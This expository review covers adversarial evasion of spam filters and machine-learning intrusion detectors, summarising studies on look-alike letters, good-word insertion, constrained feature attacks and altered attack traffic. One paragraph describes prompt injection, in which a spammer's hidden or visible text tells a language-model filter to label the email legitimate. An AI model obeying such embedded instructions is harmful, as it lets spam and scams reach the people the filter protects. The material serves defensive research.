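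A spammer can disguise a word without visibly misspelling it by using letters from another alphabet. In *Visual spoofing in content-based spam detection*, Sokolov, Olufowobi and Herndon (2020) replaced seven Latin letters, including "a", "e" and "o", with Cyrillic letters that look the same on screen. When they trained four kinds of classifier on ordinary emails and tested them on emails with the replacement letters, accuracy fell by about half.

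Sokolov and colleagues also replaced letters in the legitimate test emails, and most of the errors were legitimate messages that the classifiers labelled as spam. The result therefore does not mean that half of the spam got through. The classifiers apparently tended to label messages with few recognisable words as spam. If so, a spammer would do better to disguise a few damaging words than to replace letters throughout the message.

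The researchers also sent a scam email to a real mail service. The service flagged the original but let a version with some Cyrillic letters into the inbox. This is direct evidence of evasion, but it comes from only one message. When the researchers trained the classifiers on emails with replaced letters, accuracy returned to nearly 100%. They suggest that a filter could instead detect the language of a message and convert the foreign letters back before it extracts features, so that the spammer's change would not affect the vector.

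### The 2005 good word experiments

Most spammers cannot look up a filter's weights, so they have to guess or find out which words help. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) measured how well each approach worked, using the Hotmail data and the two filter types described earlier, naive Bayes and maximum entropy. The labels contain some errors because they came from Hotmail users who volunteered to sort some of their mail, and people make mistakes and disagree about what counts as spam.

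Lowd and Meek estimated how many added words would get half of the currently blocked spam past each filter. They first tried passive attacks, in which the spammer sends no test messages. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam. Lowd and Meek explain that many spammers already added random words, so the filters had learned to associate such words with spam.

Adding common English words helped, but the spammer needed hundreds or thousands of them. It worked better to choose the words with the highest ratio of frequency in ordinary text to frequency in a public collection of spam. This is similar to how naive Bayes calculates its weights, and the spammer can do it without the filter's training data.

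In active attacks, the spammer sends test messages and sees which ones the filter blocks. Lowd and Meek's method starts with a message that the filter only just blocks, so that adding one helpful word gets it through. The faster version collects the first such words it finds, while the slower version also compares words to find those with the largest effects.

| Source of the added words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test messages, naive Bayes | Test messages, maximum entropy |
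|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common words, best list | 898 | 845 | 0 | 0 |
| Words with high frequency ratios, best list | 112 | 149 | 0 | 0 |
| First helpful words found by testing | 59 | 20 | 3,083 | 4,262 |
| Best words found by testing | 29 | 9 | 61,982 | 68,987 |

The passive figures favour the attacker, because they come from whichever list worked best against each filter, and a spammer without feedback would not know which list that was. A spammer using the frequency-ratio list based on Reuters news articles needed only 112 words against naive Bayes but 735 against maximum entropy. One using the list based on messages from Usenet, an early discussion network, needed 257 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy.

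Sending test messages greatly reduces the number of words a spammer has to add, but the spammer needs an account behind the filter to see which ones get through. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million emails through. For a filter that protects only 1,000 accounts, they thought even 10,000 might be too many.

The maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when not under attack, but its large weights again made it easier to defeat with words the spammer had tested. The word that helped the spammer most supplied 63% of the reduction in spam score needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. In a brief test by Lowd and Meek, lowering the false positive rate from 10% to 5% made both filters more vulnerable.

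With up to 100 words added to each message, the faster attack reduced the amount of spam blocked by 63% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. After Lowd and Meek retrained the filters on spam altered in the same way, both filters blocked about as much spam under attack as they had before the attack, or slightly more.

This test favored the defender. The attacker used the same word lists before and after retraining and had no chance to search for new ones. Lowd and Meek also chose how heavily to weight the altered messages based on performance on test data, which may have made the retrained filters look better than they would be in use. In practice, the outcome depends on whether the defender can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

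Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) also concluded from these experiments that adding random or common words did not work against naive Bayes. Spammers nevertheless kept doing it. In 2016, Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues wrote in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* that spam often contained random dictionary text meant to make it look less suspicious. The practice may have helped against some filters, but its popularity does not show that it worked. A word that is rare in one filter's spam may be common in another's, so adding it can help a message pass the first filter but make the second more likely to block it.

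### Attacks on neural spam filters

Newer filters often use neural networks, which can take account of the order and context of words. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, compared six of them:

- a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads words in sequence and carries information forward
- an LSTM with an attention layer, which gives some words more influence than others
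- a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for short patterns of words
- a dense network, which passes the whole input through fully connected layers
- a transformer, which relates each word to the others in the message
- DistilBERT, a small language model that had already learned from a large body of general text

The filters were trained on three public email collections, and the main results are for one of them, Enron Spam. Its legitimate messages came from employees of the energy company Enron, and its spam came from four other sources. The test set contained about 6,700 emails, roughly half of them spam, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

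Hotoğlu and colleagues gave the LSTM each word by itself and recorded how strongly the network associated it with spam. They used these results to choose which 3% of the words to change. At the word level, they deleted the chosen words or replaced them with an unknown-word marker, synonyms or antonyms. At the character level, they changed 30% of the letters in each chosen word by inserting, deleting, swapping or replacing them.

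| Filter | Accuracy without attack | Words made unknown | Words deleted | Synonyms | Letters inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.6% | 55.4% | 65.3% | 96.3% | 64.4% |
| Dense network | 98.4% | 81.1% | 79.6% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CNN | 98.9% | 88.8% | 77.6% | 97.1% | 77.1% |
| LSTM with attention | 99.1% | 76.3% | 80.5% | 97.4% | 79.9% |
| Transformer | 97.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% | 96.6% | 85.4% |
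| DistilBERT | 97.3% | 55.4% | 81.3% | 93.8% | 63.7% |

The LSTM lost a lot of accuracy, partly because the attack used the LSTM's own classifications to choose which words to change. DistilBERT lost almost as much when the attack inserted letters, although the words had been chosen using a different network. Replacing words with synonyms had little effect, but many of the selected words had no synonym in the researchers' source, so the attack often changed very little. The small effect is therefore weak evidence that the filters captured the meaning of the replacements.

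The choice of words mattered at least as much as the kind of change. Inserting letters lowered the LSTM's accuracy to 64.4% with words chosen by the first method, but only to 95.9% with words chosen by the attention layer's weights. A third method, which removed each word from its message and measured the effect, left accuracy at 96.1% and took hours to run, while the other two took less than a minute.

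These losses do not measure how much spam would get through, because Hotoğlu and colleagues also attacked the words that made legitimate emails look legitimate, and a spammer cannot alter other people's mail. The paper defines a false positive as a legitimate message labelled as spam but later uses the term for spam that gets through, so its error counts do not give a reliable breakdown of the losses.

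Any spammer can add a legitimate-looking sentence to spam, which is a form of good word insertion. Under this attack, five of the six filters kept accuracies between 91.2% and 98.4%. The CNN's reported accuracy is 59.3%, but the text describes all six filters as highly resistant, so two of the CNN's results may have been swapped. Adding a spam sentence to legitimate mail lowered the transformer's accuracy to 56.0%, but spammers cannot make that change.

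Another result in the same set casts doubt on the sentence-level figures. DistilBERT's results for the combined attack, which adds a sentence to both kinds of email, are identical to the dense network's results for a different attack. A copying error seems more likely than a coincidence.

The filters also received only part of each email, because the researchers first removed links, numbers and punctuation and reduced words to their basic forms. The experiment therefore did not test whether a suspicious link would have exposed the spam. Hotoğlu and colleagues acknowledge that an attack may change too many words to be practical, and that it is hard to verify whether an altered message is still spam. For example, the attack may have deleted the word that would have made a reader respond.

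### Hidden text and machine-written messages

Some spammers try to show the filter and the reader different text. Email markup can display good words in the background colour, so that the filter extracts them but the reader can't see them. This changes the features for those words from 0 to 1 without changing the visible message. Markup can also split a suspicious word in the code while the mail program displays it normally, which changes its feature from 1 to 0. Virus Bulletin described the second trick as a particular focus of spammers in 2006.

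Both tricks fail if the filter extracts only the text a mail program would display, and the unusual markup can become a feature that indicates spam. Invisible characters can have an effect similar to these tricks without any markup. Hotoğlu and colleagues cite research by Boucher and colleagues in which invisible characters, look-alike letters and reordered text seriously impaired several kinds of language-processing system.

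A filter that uses a general-purpose language model to judge emails is also vulnerable to instructions in the emails themselves. A spammer controls hidden text as fully as the rest of the body, and may use it to tell the model to call the email legitimate. Removing text that readers cannot see would not stop a spammer from putting the same instruction in visible text.

Spammers can also have a language model write a new message, which can change the vocabulary, sentence structure and length at once instead of just a few words. Hotoğlu and colleagues tested their filters on 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, released in 2022. DistilBERT classified 71% of them correctly. The other five filters classified between 32.2% and 45.6% correctly, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

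It is hard to tell how much of this failure comes from machine writing. The filters had learned from Enron's mail, which was about two decades old, and the generated emails covered different topics in a different style. The filters might also struggle with recent emails written by people. Separating the two effects would require comparing human and machine versions of the same recent messages. The legitimate half of the test emails was also machine-written, so the accuracy figures do not show how much generated spam would reach an inbox.

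Generated text changes only the features that depend on an email's content, so it does not improve the reputation of the sending machine, the domain or a linked site.

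## Experiments that restrict which features may change

Researchers can measure how much protection a NIDS gets from features attackers can't change by freezing those features in stored flow records and letting an attack algorithm edit the rest. This is easy to do because nobody has to send any traffic. Unless the detector's score is linear, they normally have to run a search for edits that evade detection and count how often it succeeds.

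Sheatsley and colleagues ran a large experiment of this kind in 2020. Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues published a revised version in 2022 as *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. They expected the constraints on network traffic to make detectors harder to evade than image classifiers, but concluded that the constraints added no robustness.

### Learning which features can occur together

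Sheatsley and colleagues did not write out the rules for valid traffic by hand. They chose the transport protocol as the primary feature, meaning one whose value limits the values of others. In NSL-KDD the protocol is TCP, UDP or ICMP, which carries network error messages and pings. An algorithm then went through the training records. If at least one record combined a protocol with another feature, the algorithm treated the two as compatible. If no record did, the feature had to be zero under that protocol. Each rule has the form

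*xₖ* ⇒ (*x₁* ∈ *Y₁*) ∧ … ∧ (*xₙ* ∈ *Yₙ*)

In words, if a record uses protocol *k*, each feature *i* must have a value from the permitted set *Yᵢ*.

In NSL-KDD, the algorithm found that 112 of the classifier's 123 inputs are compatible with TCP, 27 with UDP and 29 with ICMP. Most of the recorded traffic uses TCP, so an attack can change almost every input in a typical record without breaking a rule.

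The rules are too strict because they forbid any combination that networks allow but the dataset does not contain. They are also too loose because they link each feature only to the protocol. For example, NSL-KDD records the share of recent connections that went to the same service and the share that went to different services. The two shares should add up to 1, but the rules would let an attack raise one without lowering the other. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) criticises the experiment for leaving out such mathematical links.

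### How the attack edits a record

The attack builds on the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), a method for finding the features that most influence a classifier's output. The NSL-KDD classifier gives each record one score for benign traffic and one for each of four types of attack. For every feature, JSMA calculates how a small increase would change these scores. A feature is worth increasing if the increase would raise the benign score and lower the combined score of the attack types, and worth decreasing if the increase would do the opposite.

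The original JSMA either only increases feature values or only decreases them, and the experimenter chooses which in advance. Sheatsley and colleagues adapted it to consider both directions. Their version changes the most influential feature and repeats until the classifier labels the record benign or the number of changed features reaches a limit. The limit does not restrict how much each feature changes.

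After each choice, a second algorithm repairs any violation of the learned rules.

| Chosen feature | Repair |
|---|---|
| A protocol | Switch the record to that protocol |
| Compatible with only one protocol | Switch to that protocol if the record uses another |
| Compatible with several protocols, but not the current one | Switch to the compatible protocol that helps the attack most |
| Compatible with every protocol | None |

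If the protocol changes, the algorithm also sets all incompatible features to zero and limits later choices to compatible ones.

In the earlier TFTP example, JSMA picks the FTP service as the most useful change. FTP is compatible only with TCP, so the protocol is switched to TCP as well. If the classifier still labels the record malicious, the search continues among the features compatible with TCP.

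Changing the service from TFTP to FTP alters at least four of the classifier's inputs, because each service and protocol has its own yes-or-no input. TFTP and UDP go from 1 to 0, and FTP and TCP go from 0 to 1. A footnote in the 2020 version confirms that Sheatsley and colleagues included repairs in their count of changes.

### Success under the protocol rules

For each dataset, Sheatsley and colleagues trained five neural networks on separate parts of the training data. They attacked each network directly, then tested whether the successful examples also fooled the other four. They also counted which changes the attack made most often and applied the top few to every input. For comparison, they ran the same attacks on two image datasets, which have no such rules.

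| Dataset | Accuracy before attack | Direct attack | Successful examples tried on another network | Same changes to every input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 77% | 99–100% | 51–93% | 100% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 75% | 100% | 50–97% | 88–100% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98% | 99–100% | 2–53% | 24–42% |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 82% | 94–99% | 0.5–3% | 27–44% |

In the run on one NSL-KDD network, the attack changed an average of 4.18 inputs, or 3.39% of the total. Switching the service and protocol, as in the TFTP example, would account for almost all of those changes. For attacks that give an ordinary user administrator rights, the 2022 version lists a success rate of 3.99%. This is probably a misprint for 99%, with the 3 left over from the 2020 version, which numbers the attack types and lists this one as number 3.

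The table does not isolate the effect of the constraints, because the network and image classifiers also differ in other ways. The network classifiers have 123 and 196 inputs, while the image classifiers have 784 and 2,700. Sheatsley and colleagues attribute the weakness of the network classifiers partly to their small number of inputs. Attacking the same NSL-KDD classifier with and without the rules would be a clearer test.

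The classifiers were also weak before any attack. Their 77% accuracy was normal for neural networks on NSL-KDD, but if such a classifier only barely flags a record, small changes can be enough to evade detection.

In nearly all the successful NSL-KDD examples, the attack set the service to IRC, an old chat system, and raised a count of accessed files that the dataset derives from packet contents. In the training data, records with IRC or a high count were mostly benign, so the classifier had learned to treat both as signs of harmless traffic. But an attacker who wants to break into a web server cannot turn the connection into a chat session. They might be able to access more files after breaking in, but this depends on the attack.

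### Freezing features at random

Sheatsley and colleagues recognised that changing certain features could destroy an attack. They froze features at random and tested whether evasion was still possible, but did not try to work out which changes would destroy an attack.

They trained a new classifier on the full NSL-KDD training set and chose the 100 attacks of each type that it classified correctly with the most confidence. It had classified only 17 attacks of one type correctly, so they used 317 attacks in total. They then froze between 1 and 41 of the dataset's original features. When there were more than 1,500 ways to choose a given number of features, they tried 1,500 of them at random.

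This produced 55,723 sets of frozen features and, according to the paper, 17,664,191 adversarial examples. The second figure is exactly 55,723 × 317, so it includes every attempt, even the failed ones. One set froze all 41 features, leaving nothing to change.

The success rate began to fall when only about 12 features were free to change, and it was slightly below 50% with five. Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that stricter constraints would have little effect on an attacker's success.

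That conclusion is too strong, because the features a sender controls are not a random selection. There are 749,398 ways to choose five features from 41. An average success rate of about 50% could mean that every set works about half the time, or that half the sets always work and the rest never do. A defender needs the success rate for the features that attackers can change, which the average does not provide.

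Many of the random sets also included features that a real attacker might be unable to change. About 23% of all five-feature sets contain the service, the count of accessed files or both. The published repair algorithm also does not check whether a feature is frozen before changing the protocol or setting features to zero, so some successes may have involved changes to frozen features.

The result does show that the classifier's weakness extended beyond the two most useful features. Even if every feature set containing one of them led to evasion, those sets would account for only about half of the successes. The chosen attacks were also the ones the classifier recognised most confidently, so they were not borderline cases. Removing a few suspicious features from such a model, or reducing the number of features without considering who controls them, is unlikely to make it safe.

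Sheatsley and colleagues edited feature vectors but generated no traffic. They say that building a flow by hand to match a chosen vector is intractable, and suggest that attackers could use a commercial traffic generator instead.

### Freezing fields that would break the connection

In another early experiment, Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian (2020) chose which features to freeze based on what the features mean. In *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, they fixed the protocol, service and connection status flag in NSL-KDD, because changing them would stop the traffic from working. This ruled out the switch to IRC that Sheatsley and colleagues' attack relied on. In total, they fixed 93 of the classifier's inputs and allowed 29 to change.

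They only allowed numerical features to increase, and made sure the shares of connections to the same service and to different services still added up to 1.

Alhajjar and colleagues tried four ways of choosing the changes and tested the results on eleven classifiers. Before the changes, the classifiers missed 37% of attacks on average.

| How the attack chose its changes | Average share of attacks missed |
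|---|---|
| No changes | 37% |
| Particle swarm, a search modelled on flocking animals | 57% |
| Random changes, keeping the best result | 58% |
| Genetic algorithm, a search modelled on evolution | 66% |
| Neural network trained to generate changes | 66% |

Evasion was therefore still common when the attack could not change the service. Much of the effect did not depend on a sophisticated search, since random changes worked about as well as the particle swarm.

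Results differed widely between classifiers, which the averages do not show. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, missed 32% of the original attacks but only 1% of those changed by the particle swarm. The changes were chosen to fool a group of four other classifiers, and they made the attacks easier for gradient boosting to detect. An attacker who does not know which classifier the defender uses could likewise make attacks easier to detect.

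### Projecting a record back onto the rules

Freezing some features does not keep the record's other values consistent. Many later attacks use projection, in which the algorithm moves the record back to values that obey the constraints after each edit. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues described a version with three parts. A mask freezes the features that cannot change without breaking the protocol or the attack. Clipping keeps the other features within the range recorded for that type of attack. Equations then recalculate every feature that depends on others.

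Suppose an attack edits the flow from the port-scanning example, in which the client sent 321 bytes in 6 packets. Assume that the client sent no more than 480 bytes in any recorded scan.

| Feature | Original | Attack's edit | After mask | After clipping | After equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client bytes | 321 | 600 | 600 | 480 | 480 |
| Client packets | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Mean client packet size | 53.5 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
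| Server bytes | 451 | 300 | 451 | 451 | 451 |
| Total bytes | 772 | 900 | 900 | 900 | 931 |

The attack lowered the mean packet size to 40 bytes, but the projection then raised it to 80. If the classifier associates large packets with malicious traffic, it may rate the final record as more malicious than the original. Experimenters therefore have to measure the attack's success after the projection.

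Clipping also only approximates what an attacker can do. A scanner could send more bytes than any scan in the dataset, and a particular attacker may be unable to produce some values within the recorded range.

Zhang and colleagues developed their changes on substitute classifiers and tested them on ten others. Their attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on average. JSMA, the method that Sheatsley and colleagues had adapted, evaded one simple neural network 98% of the time but another less than 5%. A high success rate against a single model is therefore weak evidence of how well other detectors would resist the same attack.

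The order of the steps matters too. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) recalculates dependent features first, then shrinks the changes if they exceed a limit on their total size. Shrinking can break the equations again. Suppose the client's bytes rise from 300 to 900 and its packets from 6 to 12, so that the mean bytes per packet rise from 50 to 75. Halving all three changes gives 600 bytes, 9 packets and a mean of 62.5, but the actual mean for 600 bytes in 9 packets is 66.7.

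Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, use penalties instead of projection. They write the constraints as *g*(*x*) ≤ *b* and look for the smallest change *δ* that causes a wrong label while satisfying

*g*(*x* + *δ*) ≤ *b*

The algorithm adds a penalty for each broken constraint and adjusts the penalties' weights as it searches. It can handle nonlinear constraints, such as a mean that depends on a total and a count. Nishad and colleagues count an attempt as successful only if it fools the classifier and satisfies every constraint. On datasets from several fields, including network traffic, their method's success rate was 2.9 to 47.9 percentage points higher than the best earlier method's.

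Their attacker can still change any feature directly as long as the resulting record satisfies the constraints, so the experiment does not test whether a sender could produce it.

Some recent experiments use no constraints. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) applies five attacks to security classifiers without checking whether the resulting inputs are valid. It acknowledges that a realistic test would need to separate the features an attacker controls from those derived from other features or limited by protocols.

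### Opposite results in 2026

Two experiments from 2026 froze the server's packets and bytes, as well as the protocol, but reached very different results.

Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, studied detectors for networks of connected devices, such as those in smart homes and factories. The attack could directly change only three of the detectors' 13 features: the flow's duration and the numbers of packets and bytes the client sent. Five others, such as total bytes and packet rates, changed as a result. The server's packet and byte counts, the protocol and the two port numbers stayed fixed.

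The attack moves the three controllable features towards their averages in benign traffic in up to ten steps. At each step it changes them separately and in every combination, projects the result back onto valid values, and tests it on a substitute classifier. Debicha and colleagues then tested the altered records on the defender's classifiers, which were trained on different data.

Before the attack, all the classifiers scored above 90% on the standard measures of detection. Afterwards, they detected between 49% and 64% of the altered attacks on average, depending on the classifier. For denial-of-service attacks, changing only the duration was usually enough to evade detection. On one of the two datasets, the average change in duration ranged from 0.10 to 1.05 seconds, depending on the type of attack.

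The algorithm edits flow records and does not generate packets, despite the paper's title. It can raise the client's packet count without changing the server's, which may be hard to reproduce over TCP because the server sends acknowledgements.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* reports much stronger detectors. Each classifier used 82 features, including the 42 changeable ones described earlier, and was set to flag about 1% of benign traffic. When the attacker could roughly double a typical feature, the four classifiers detected 90.9% to 99.7% of the altered attacks. The two made of decision trees, random forest and XGBoost, still detected more than 99% when the attacker could increase a typical feature about fivefold.

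A weak search could have produced such high detection rates, so the paper also tested attacks designed for decision trees. A tree compares features with fixed thresholds, and its output can change only if a feature crosses one. One search tried values just above and below thresholds within the attacker's reach. An exact search that considered all the changes together confirmed the results.

The two experiments may disagree because the 40 fixed features in the larger set provided enough evidence of an attack by themselves. However, the experiments also used different datasets and allowed changes of different sizes, and neither tested these differences separately. The attacker's knowledge does not explain the disagreement, because Debicha and colleagues' attack relied on a substitute classifier, while several attacks in the other experiment used the target's own scores or internal details.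 The type of classifier is not the whole explanation either, since both experiments tested random forest and XGBoost.

The choice of frozen features is also debatable. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* treats the server's packet count as directly changeable, while the other two experiments freeze it. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) argues that success rates from edited feature vectors systematically overestimate what attackers can achieve with real traffic. However, as explained earlier, freezing the server's features completely can underestimate what attackers can achieve.

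The detectors that resisted altered attacks still had trouble detecting unfamiliar ones. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* also removed one type of attack at a time from the training data and tested the classifiers on that type. Random forest detected an average of 76.2% of these attacks, XGBoost 40.2%, and the two neural networks 25.8% and 22.8%. An attacker may therefore evade a detector by switching to a technique missing from its training data, even when small changes to a familiar attack would not work.

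## Producing real traffic with the intended features

The attack algorithms in the previous section return feature vectors. To use a vector, an attacker has to send traffic that the flow extractor will turn into that vector. Sometimes no such traffic exists, and when it does, the attacker may have no practical way to find or send it.

### Why attackers cannot run feature extraction backwards

A spammer facing a bag-of-words filter can change a feature from 0 to 1 by adding the word. An attacker can't change flow features as directly. Suppose an attack algorithm finds that the flow from the port-scanning example would pass as benign if its mean client packet size rose from 53.5 to 70 bytes. The client sent 321 bytes in 6 packets, so it would have to send 420 bytes in the same number of packets.

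An attacker could reach the target mean packet size by padding one packet with 99 bytes or by adding 16 or 17 bytes to every packet. The two options give the flow different maximum packet sizes and standard deviations, and it may be that neither option produces the values the algorithm chose for those features. If the algorithm also chose a maximum of 60 bytes, no packets could match the vector, because the mean packet size cannot exceed the maximum.

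Researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. In *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) add that feature extraction is not differentiable. An attacker who knows an image classifier can calculate how its score responds to a tiny change in each pixel. But a sender can't add a fraction of a packet, and each added packet changes counts, totals, means and gaps together. The attacker therefore has to try changes to the traffic and extract the features again to see the effect.

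An attacker who knows which packets to send may still be unable to send them. An attack tool may have a setting for speed but none for the size of a particular packet. Verkerken and colleagues note that adding an exact number of bytes to a single packet may be infeasible, especially if the connection is encrypted.

The network can still change what the router records. Suppose the attacker sends six packets of 70 bytes each. If one is lost after the router has recorded it, the client sends it again, and the router records seven packets and 490 bytes. If the packet is lost before it reaches the router, the router records six packets but a longer gap between two of them.

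### Three places to intervene

An experimenter can simulate evasion by changing feature vectors, captured packets, or what the attacker does on their own machine.

| Place | What the experimenter does | What a real attacker would need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature vector | Edits the numbers after extraction | Control of the program that extracts features | No traffic may match the result |
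| Captured packets | Edits a recording and extracts its features again | Control of the router, or a way to send the edited packets | The recording does not show how the target and network would have reacted |
| Attacker's host | Runs the attack differently and records the new traffic | The access the attacker already has | The experimenter cannot choose the feature changes in advance |

Editing captured packets avoids some of the errors that come from editing vectors, because the extractor recalculates every total and mean. But the recording still contains the server's replies to the original packets. Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi's attack, which adds random bytes to packets, has this limitation. Verkerken and colleagues point out that larger packets also use more bandwidth, which can change the packets' timing and order.

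Verkerken and colleagues accept replaying an edited traffic recording as a realistic attack if the attacker has the necessary administrator rights. But they insist on testing the detector on what the router captures during the replay, not on the edited file.

### Searching for packets that match a target

Han and colleagues search for suitable packets in two steps. Let *f* be the feature vector of the original attack, *C′* a substitute classifier that the attacker trains, and *h* the score above which it raises an alert. The attacker first looks for a vector *f\** that is as close as possible to *f* and satisfies

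*C′*(*f\**) < *h*

This vector need not correspond to any real traffic. It is only a target for the second step, in which the attacker looks for altered traffic *t̂* that minimises

distance(*E′*(*t̂*), *f\**)

where *E′* is the attacker's own copy of the feature extractor. The search covers only alterations that should leave the attack working. It rarely has to match the target exactly, since a nearby vector may also pass as benign.

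To find targets, Han and colleagues train two neural networks against each other. One turns malicious vectors into more benign-looking ones, and the other is trained to distinguish these from real benign vectors. The second network also serves as the substitute classifier. The attacker needs benign traffic from a network they control, but doesn't need any output from the detector they want to evade.

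The second step uses particle swarm optimisation, in which many candidate versions of the traffic move towards the best ones found so far. A candidate may delay the original packets but cannot delete or reorder them. It may also include extra packets, with adjustable timing and size, that the target should ignore. The attacker limits the number of extra packets and the total time.

The search is large even with these limits. Each original packet needs two numbers, one for its timing and one for how many extra packets precede it, and each extra packet needs three more. With *N* original packets and up to *l* extra packets for each, the number of values to choose is

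*D* = *N*(3*l* + 2)

For 1,000 packets and a limit of two extra packets for each, this gives 8,000 values.

Han and colleagues tested the method on six kinds of attack from two datasets, including port scans, password guessing and botnet traffic. One of their targets was Kitsune, which calculates running statistics of packet sizes, counts and timing, then uses small neural networks to flag unusual traffic. In half of the cases against Kitsune, more than 97% of the altered traffic evaded detection.

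This is much stronger evidence than an edited vector, because each result started from a sequence of packets. However, the traffic was recorded, so the evidence does not fully capture how a live network would respond. Han and colleagues reduce this problem by adding packets that should not trigger a reply, so the target's recorded packets remain plausible.

In one version of the attack, the attacker knows exactly which features the detector uses. Han and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that researchers often publish the features. In the other version, the attacker builds an approximate feature extractor from general knowledge of such systems. Both versions target detectors that ignore packet contents and mainly catch attacks that involve volume or repetition, such as floods and password guessing.

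### Running the attack differently

In a host-space perturbation, the attacker pursues the same goal in a different way rather than starting from a target vector. For example, they might scan more slowly, use another program, or have an infected machine contact its controller at different intervals.

The attacker cannot gain extra machines or privileges for this purpose, and must expect the detector to catch the original operations. Evasion is not guaranteed. The features may change a lot, because Verkerken and colleagues do not require the attacker to stay close to the original feature vector.

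They searched the literature for earlier tests of this kind. Starting from six well-known papers, they collected 316 works that those papers reviewed or that were linked to them by citation. They kept the 201 that used terms such as "adversarial attack" at least three times. Two researchers examined how each of these works changed its inputs. They found none in which the attacker varied the commands used to launch the attack.

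Catillo and colleagues came closest in 2024, when they delayed traffic by changing the attacking machine's network settings. That requires administrator rights and slows the machine's benign traffic to the same target. Verkerken and colleagues say it could count as a host-space perturbation for an attacker with those rights, but they found no description of what the attacker was assumed to be able to do. They acknowledge that their selection method may have missed some papers.

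### One option in a password-guessing tool

Their main experiment concerns Patator, a tool that tries many combinations of usernames and passwords to log in to a server. Patator has an option to keep a connection open after a failed login. With the option on, it keeps guessing until the server ends the connection, which a common SSH server does after six failures by default. With the option off, it closes the connection after each guess and opens another.

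Both variants try the same passwords and need the same privileges, but 600 guesses take about 100 connections with the option on and 600 connections with it off. Each connection becomes a separate flow.

Verkerken and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on flows from the corrected 2017 and 2018 CIC-IDS datasets, which include the attack only in the variant with several guesses per connection. They could not rerun the attack on the original networks, so they used a network simulator to produce flows with one guess per connection. They also ran both variants between two machines on a home network with more than 35 active devices. Every classifier detected at least 99.3% of the flows from the variant in its training data and flagged fewer than 0.1% of benign flows.

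The table gives the share of flows each classifier detected from the variant it was not trained on. In the last column, the classifiers were trained on connections with one guess and tested on connections with several. The other columns show the reverse.

| Classifier | 2017 data, this attack only | 2017 data, all attack types | 2018 data | Home network | Home network, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
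| Decision tree | 22.4% | 21.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forest | 49.0% | 7.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient boosting | 98.6% | <0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Support vector machine | 0% | <0.1% | 0% | 49.0% | 100% |
| Neural network | 0% | <0.1% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Most classifiers failed completely, but the exceptions depended on the training data. Gradient boosting detected nearly all the new flows when password guessing was the only attack in its 2017 training data, but almost none when it was trained on every attack type in that dataset. On the home network, the neural network missed every flow from one variant when trained on the other, but not when the two were swapped.

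These detection rates are per flow, and a defender may need only one alert to discover the attack. At a rate of 7.3%, an attacker who opened 600 connections would trigger about 44 alerts. Verkerken and colleagues count the random forest with that rate as bypassed, along with the decision tree that detected 22.4% and the random forest that detected 49%. Defenders would probably notice those attacks, so the detection rates of zero are much stronger evidence of evasion.

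The one-guess variant also makes about six times as many connections for the same number of guesses. The classifiers did not use features that count recent connections, such as those in UNSW-NB15. A detector with such features might catch this variant more easily.

### Other tools and network conditions

Verkerken and colleagues then tested the classifiers trained on several guesses per connection against other changes. They replaced Patator with Hydra or Medusa, which do the same job. They also kept Patator and its original option but varied the network conditions across 24 settings, using three levels of delay with every combination of 5% packet loss, 5% corruption and 5% duplication turned on or off. Finally, they ran the original attack from a newer version of the operating system.

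Each cell gives the detection rate for the classifier trained on 2017 data, then for the one trained on 2018 data.

| Classifier | Hydra | Medusa | 24 network settings | Newer operating system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.9% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 74.3% / 72.9% | 75.0% / 75.0% |
| Random forest | 1.8% / 0% | 65.8% / 0% | 99.3% / 0% | 84.9% / 0% |
| Gradient boosting | 2.1% / 0% | 0.5% / 0% | 88.3% / 72.9% | 95.6% / 75.0% |
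| Support vector machine | 89.0% / 89.5% | 21.4% / 33.4% | 74.9% / 73.3% | 75.0% / 75.0% |
| Neural network | 94.1% / 90.2% | 22.1% / 87.9% | 82.2% / 74.9% | 76.8% / 75.0% |

Attackers can change the tool without special rights, and doing so often evaded detection, although the support vector machine and the neural network still caught most of Hydra's flows. Changing the network conditions requires administrator rights and mostly failed. The random forest trained on 2018 data missed all the flows, but the other nine classifiers detected between 72.9% and 99.3% of them. More control over the machine therefore does not necessarily give an attacker a better way to evade detection.

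In the benchmark tests, the random forest missed all the simulated flows even when Patator ran with its original option, so its 0% against the one-guess variant may be due to the simulator rather than the change of option. The other classifiers recognised most of the simulated flows when the option stayed the same, so the change of option is a likelier explanation for their failures. The home-network test avoids this problem because both variants ran on the same real machines.

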